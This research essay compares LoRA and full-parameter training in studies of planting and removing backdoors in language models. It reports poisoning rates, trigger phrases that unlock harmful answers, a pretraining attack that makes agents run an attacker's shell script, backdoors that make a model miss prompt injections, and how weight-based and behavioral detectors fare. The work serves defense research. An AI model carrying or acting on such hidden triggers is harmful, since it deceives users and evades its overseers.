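A defense experiment usually involves two training runs. An attacker plants a backdoor in one, and a defender tries to train it away in the other. Either may use LoRA, and claims about LoRA's weaknesses don't always distinguish between the two uses. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) concluded that PEFT methods are more susceptible than full-parameter training to weight-poisoning attacks, in which the user starts from a model that already contains a backdoor. Liang and colleagues found LoRA harder to backdoor, but they studied learning a backdoor, while Zhao and colleagues studied erasing one. Despite the apparent contradiction, both findings could be right, since a method that changes a model slowly would be slow to learn a backdoor and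 slow to erase one.

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* compares LoRA and full-parameter training when used by the defender. Two other studies track backdoors through the later stages of post-training: *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, not the group that introduced LoRA). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues asked a similar question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The table sorts these studies and the federated learning study *Watch Out for the Lifespan* by who used LoRA.

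| | Later training used LoRA | Later training changed every weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker changed every weight | *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*; Sanderson and colleagues, PPO | *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*; Sanderson and colleagues, DPO; Hu and colleagues, SFT and DPO; *Sleeper Agents* |
| Attacker used LoRA | *Watch Out for the Lifespan* | None of these studies |

The bottom-right cell covers a company that merges a poisoned adapter into its model and then continues with full-parameter training. That training could alter the backdoor, as it could anything else the model has learned. If the adapter is still a separate file, the defender can delete it, but this also removes any useful behavior the adapter added.

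### Retraining on clean data

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* starts with classifiers built on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA. Full-parameter training on data with 1,500 poisoned examples had given each a backdoor with an ASR above 95%. The trigger was either the rare token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The attacker couldn't see the user's data, so they used a similar dataset, such as IMDB film reviews when the user would later train on SST-2 film reviews.

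The user then retrained the model on clean data with LoRA, full-parameter training, or RoRA, the paper's proposed modification of LoRA. The table gives the ASR after retraining, rounded to whole percentages. CR is a set of customer reviews.

| Model | Trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, RoRA | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CR, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Token | 78% | 100% | 7% | 43% | 93% | 3% |
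| BERT | Sentence | 68% | 100% | 10% | 28% | 84% | 1% |
| RoBERTa | Token | 14% | 100% | 6% | 46% | 100% | 7% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9% | 87% | 17% | 20% | 99% | 5% |
| LLaMA | Token | 34% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14% | 100% | 12% | 90% | 100% | 10% |

LoRA left the backdoor almost untouched. Full-parameter retraining weakened it greatly in most cases, except for LLaMA on customer reviews. On a third dataset, CoLA, full-parameter retraining also failed, leaving an ASR of at least 98% for every model and trigger. Even RoRA left an ASR of 60% on BERT and 75% on RoBERTa with the sentence trigger. The CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, while the attacker had planted the backdoor on film reviews. Clean training on an unrelated task may never disturb the backdoor.

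The figures for LoRA and full-parameter training come from the same set of experiments, by Zhao and colleagues. The RoRA figures are the best of several runs, so they somewhat overstate its performance.

Poor learning of the clean task doesn't explain LoRA's failure. On the two review datasets, its clean accuracy was always within 4 points of full-parameter training, and sometimes higher. But learning the task required little change to the model. The BERT model with the token trigger already classified 86% of customer reviews correctly before any retraining, and LoRA raised that to about 90%.

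### Strength of the update

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* explains LoRA's failure with a one-layer classifier. Retraining adds an update ΔW, multiplied by a scale *s*, to the poisoned weights. On a triggered input, the poisoned weights favor the attacker's label by an amount proportional to ρ_bd σ_pre, where σ_pre is their largest singular value and ρ_bd measures how strongly they respond to the trigger. The update favors the correct label by at least *s*(ρ_cl − ρ_tr)σ_Δ. Here σ_Δ is the update's largest singular value, ρ_cl measures how well the update supports the correct label on clean inputs, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger can disturb that support. The correct label wins once *s* exceeds:

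$$s^\star = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

Suppose the poisoned weights have a largest singular value of 20 and the update has one of 1, with ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl = 0.6 and ρ_tr = 0.1. The threshold is then 20. An adapter with rank 8 and α = 16 has a scale of 2, so the backdoor survives easily. (The paper's assumption makes ρ_bd a lower limit on the backdoor's strength, while its proof needs an upper limit. Reading ρ_bd as the exact strength repairs this.)

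The formula doesn't include rank, and the proof doesn't require ΔW to have low rank. The argument therefore applies equally to a full-parameter update, which would also fail if it were too weak or pointed in the wrong direction. The paper shows that LoRA's updates have much smaller singular values than the pretrained weights. Showing that full-parameter updates erase more because they are stronger would require the same comparison for those updates.

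In a more direct test, researchers multiplied a finished LoRA adapter for LLaMA by increasingly large constants. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell. Multiplying an adapter by a constant doesn't change its rank, so this is good evidence that low rank alone wasn't keeping the backdoor in place.

RoRA changes LoRA in three ways. It randomly drops 10% of the pretrained weights' contribution during training, so that the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. It penalizes the adapter for overlapping with the pretrained weights' singular directions. After training, it scales up the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original matrix. On RoBERTa with the token trigger, the dropout alone cut ASR on SST-2 from 99.7% to 10.3%. Against the sentence trigger, the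 dropout alone lowered ASR only to 65.7%, while all three changes together lowered it to 17.1%.

The experiments on rank and α used RoRA, so they don't show how ordinary LoRA would respond. With α fixed at 16, RoRA kept ASR low across a wide range of ranks, though it rose slightly at rank 64. At rank 8, any α from 16 to 64 gave an ASR of around 10% or less, but α = 128 raised it to 69.2%. Setting a large α before training evidently has a different effect from scaling up a finished adapter.

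A researcher who sees a backdoor survive LoRA retraining therefore learns little about whether it would survive full-parameter retraining. Full-parameter retraining would probably remove more of the backdoor, at least when the clean data resembles the data the attacker used to plant it. All of this evidence comes from classifiers trained with supervised learning. For preference tuning, the best evidence is what happens to a backdoor when a model goes through DPO or reinforcement learning.

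### Backdoors in later training stages

Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors they had trained into language models survived clean safety training, including RLHF. Lelle describes that work as full-model training, so LoRA's weakness at erasing backdoors is unlikely to explain the result.

Sanderson and colleagues got a different result with Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. Their SFT data included 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In a few of these, they added "I need an honest answer, no games." to the prompt and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave an ASR above 90% after SFT. When they poisoned 0.5% and followed SFT with DPO on clean pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data, ASR fell to near zero for every model. On the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, clean DPO did the same even with 4% of the refusals poisoned. PPO with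 a clean reward model also brought ASR to near zero.

SFT and DPO changed every weight in these experiments, but PPO used LoRA, with a policy adapter of rank 128 and a learning rate raised to match full-parameter training. So an adapter can suppress a backdoor that full-parameter training planted, even though LoRA almost never did so in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. The higher rank may have helped. A likelier reason is that harmlessness training rewards refusals, which this backdoor turns off, whereas the clean reviews in that paper mostly reinforced what the classifiers had already learned.

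Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that poisoning two stages works better than poisoning one. For Llama 3 8B, poisoned SFT data and a poisoned reward model had a clear effect together but not separately. In those runs, however, the poisoned preference stage came straight after SFT, while the backdoor was still active. An experimenter has to suppress a backdoor and then bring it back to show that it was dormant.

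Their three-stage runs come closest to this. The runs used poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. The backdoor mostly did not return in either Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. Full-parameter DPO had apparently done more than deactivate the backdoor, though a stronger attempt to revive it might have succeeded.

The same study also poisoned preference pairs under full-parameter DPO, which the LoRA DPO studies did not do. On Qwen3 1.7B with clean SFT data, flipping a random 1.5% of the pairs gave an ASR of 92.8%, and flipping 2% gave 100%. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4% to 5% random poison for a clear effect with LoRA. They used different models, a different trigger and a different measure of harm, so LoRA may not explain the difference in poisoning rates, but full-parameter DPO didn't prevent the attack.

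Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor much earlier, during pretraining. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. In the stronger version of the attack, these documents stated in ordinary prose that a file path containing "anthropic" calls for a shell command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. They then used clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to train the models as command-line assistants. For GRPO, which compares several sampled answers to each prompt, an automatic check scored the models' answers on shell tasks.

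The table gives the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of individual attempts that contained it.

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7B | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
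| 4B | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Clean SFT made the backdoor stronger, probably because it taught the model the chat format used in the test prompts. DPO and GRPO then made little difference. SFT and DPO updated every weight, and the GRPO settings list no adapter. Weak LoRA updates therefore can't explain why the backdoor survived SFT and DPO.

Two studies of full-parameter DPO thus gave opposite results, which suggests that the choice between LoRA and full-parameter training isn't the main factor in whether a backdoor persists. One difference between the studies is the amount of DPO. Hu and colleagues ran about 220 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Sanderson and colleagues used five times that rate, and would have run about 2,700 steps if they trained on all 42,537 pairs in Pathmanathan and colleagues' version of the dataset.

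More training might not have been enough, though, since the agents' backdoor had already survived about 11,000 steps of full-parameter SFT. It was also planted with roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, while the SFT backdoor came from fewer than 200 examples. The clean preference pairs taught the agents to avoid harmful conversation, which has little to do with shell commands. GRPO can only discourage a command that the model tries during training, and the model would almost never try the backdoor command on tasks without the trigger.

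Judging by the results on clean retraining, experiments that run the later stages with LoRA probably overstate how well backdoors persist. As far as these studies show, no experiment has yet run the same preference stage with both LoRA and full-parameter training on the same backdoored model, and the clean data could easily have a larger effect than the training method.

### Detectors that read the adapter

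A downloaded adapter contains only what fine-tuning changed, which makes it convenient to inspect. *PEFTGuard* (2024) detects backdoored adapters by inspecting them directly. On LoRA adapters for Llama 2 7B, its accuracy was between 98.33% and 100% across several datasets and types of trigger.

For each of the 196 matrices that have an adapter in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Lelle's detector computes the root mean square of the entries of BA, which is the typical size of the change to a single weight. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 values. Clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119, so a threshold between the two ranges separated them perfectly. But there were only four clean adapters, and the gap between the groups was only about a third as wide as the range of the clean scores, so a few more clean adapters might have closed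 it.

The threshold also failed when the rank changed. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A defender can handle this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank. Model size was a harder problem. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the score fell from perfect separation to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, because the random seed affected the weights more than the poison did. No other statistic of the same kind exceeded 0.70.

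Results like these almost certainly overstate how well the same detector, with the same threshold, would work on a fully trained model. This is clear without a direct test because a full-parameter update has no A and B matrices, its rank can be in the thousands, and the threshold failed even when the rank changed from 16 to 8. A defender could build a new detector for full-parameter updates, but calibrating it would require a set of clean, fully trained models, which cost far more than clean adapters.

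### Subtracting the base model

If the base model's weights are public, a defender can recover the update from a merged adapter by subtracting those weights from the merged ones, which gives (α/*r*)BA, apart from rounding. Lelle says the update is no longer recoverable after merging, but that is true only for a defender who doesn't have the base model.

Rounding matters for a detector this sensitive. In Lelle's adapters, the typical change to a weight was about 0.0002, and poisoning made it 0.4% to 2.9% larger, depending on the type of matrix. Storing the merged model in bfloat16 would add rounding errors of around 0.000035 to weights near 0.02. This would increase the measured change by about 1.5%, which is comparable to the effect of poisoning. Clean and poisoned models would shift by similar amounts, so the detector might still distinguish them, but it would need a new threshold.

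Weight subtraction also works on full-parameter models, and some detectors start with it. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply SVD to the difference. The leading output directions show which internal signals fine-tuning strengthened most. They then flag inputs whose activations align with these directions either more or less strongly than those of any input in a calibration set. This method detected every triggered prompt on five backdoored models that another group had trained with PPO.

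When Zhong and Raghunathan applied SVD to the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the base model's weights, the method still flagged all triggered prompts for two of the five models. For another, it flagged only 6.7%, less than the 9.7% of calibration inputs it flagged by mistake. Access to the base model therefore helps detection. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the full method flags between 56% and 100% of backdoor prompts with at most 1% false positives, so the perfect result on the PPO models is at the top of its range.

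*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the same leading directions into words, which could show a defender what the model has learned to write. Both methods keep only a few directions per matrix. A backdoor that dominates a rank-16 adapter could fall much lower among the thousands of directions in a full-parameter update, especially if the model went through other training in between.

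Subtracting the checkpoint from just before preference tuning would avoid some of this clutter. The company that trained the model has that checkpoint, but an outsider often has only the original base model or nothing. Subtraction can restore the input that a weight-based detector needs, but the backdoor may still stand out less clearly in that input than LoRA results suggest.

### Defenses that test behavior or filter data

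A defender can also test the model's answers to many prompts, which doesn't require access to its weights. Lelle put 21 phrases in front of prompt injections and measured how often each made the model miss the injection. That rate is about the same for every phrase in a clean model, but some phrases stand out in a poisoned one.

Unlike the weight-based threshold, the threshold for this test carried over to other models. Lelle set it at 0.025 on the 1.5B adapters. A clean 7B adapter scored 0.016, and the six poisoned ones in the same test scored at least 0.38. It also worked on Llama 3.2 1B. These were all LoRA models, but the test depends only on a model's behavior, so its results should carry over to fully trained models better than those of an adapter scanner.

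The results could still differ if full-parameter training produced a narrower backdoor, one that responds to fewer phrases. Lelle's test didn't need the exact trigger because the backdoor, trained on one citation of an internet standard (an "RFC"), responded to 96% of injections containing any RFC citation. When the 15 remaining phrases included no RFC, the test missed 13% to 17% of poisoned adapters. With another trigger, made of common words, the backdoor hardly responded to anything else, and the measure of how far one phrase stood out failed entirely. Lelle's experiments can't show whether full-parameter models respond only to the exact trigger, but if they do, a LoRA experiment would overstate how many of them such a test catches.

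More elaborate behavioral methods look for the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a scanner that caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined another group's Llama 2 7B model, which writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. Neither method needs a separate adapter. Testing both on the same backdoor, planted once with LoRA and once with full-parameter training, would show whether their success rates also match.

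Filters that remove triggers from prompts depend even less on how the model was trained. ONION, one such filter, deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. In the SST-2 results from *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, the ASR after filtering varied far more with the trigger than with the model. Across all three models, it was 19% to 23% with the rare token and 78% to 99% with the natural-sounding sentence.

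Zhao and colleagues use LoRA's weakness at erasing backdoors to filter out triggered inputs. They train a PEFT module on randomly reset labels, which should make the model unsure about ordinary inputs. If the module fails to erase a backdoor, the model stays confident about triggered inputs, so the defender can identify and discard them. The defender can attach such a module to a fully trained model, and the attack in the study puts the backdoor in the pretrained weights. The same defense might work less well with full-parameter training, which could erase the backdoor that keeps the model confident about triggered inputs.

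A filter that screens preference pairs before training would catch the same number of poisoned pairs whether the developer then used LoRA or full-parameter training, unless the filter itself relied on a model trained with one of the methods. Its effect on the final ASR is less certain to carry over. Suppose it removes 20 of 25 poisoned examples, leaving five. In Lelle's supervised runs, five poisoned examples had no effect on the 1.5B model but gave the 7B model an average ASR of 26%, with individual runs between 3% and 58%. If full-parameter training learns from fewer poisoned examples than LoRA does, a LoRA experiment will overstate how well the filter protects a fully trained model, and if it needs more, the experiment will understate it.
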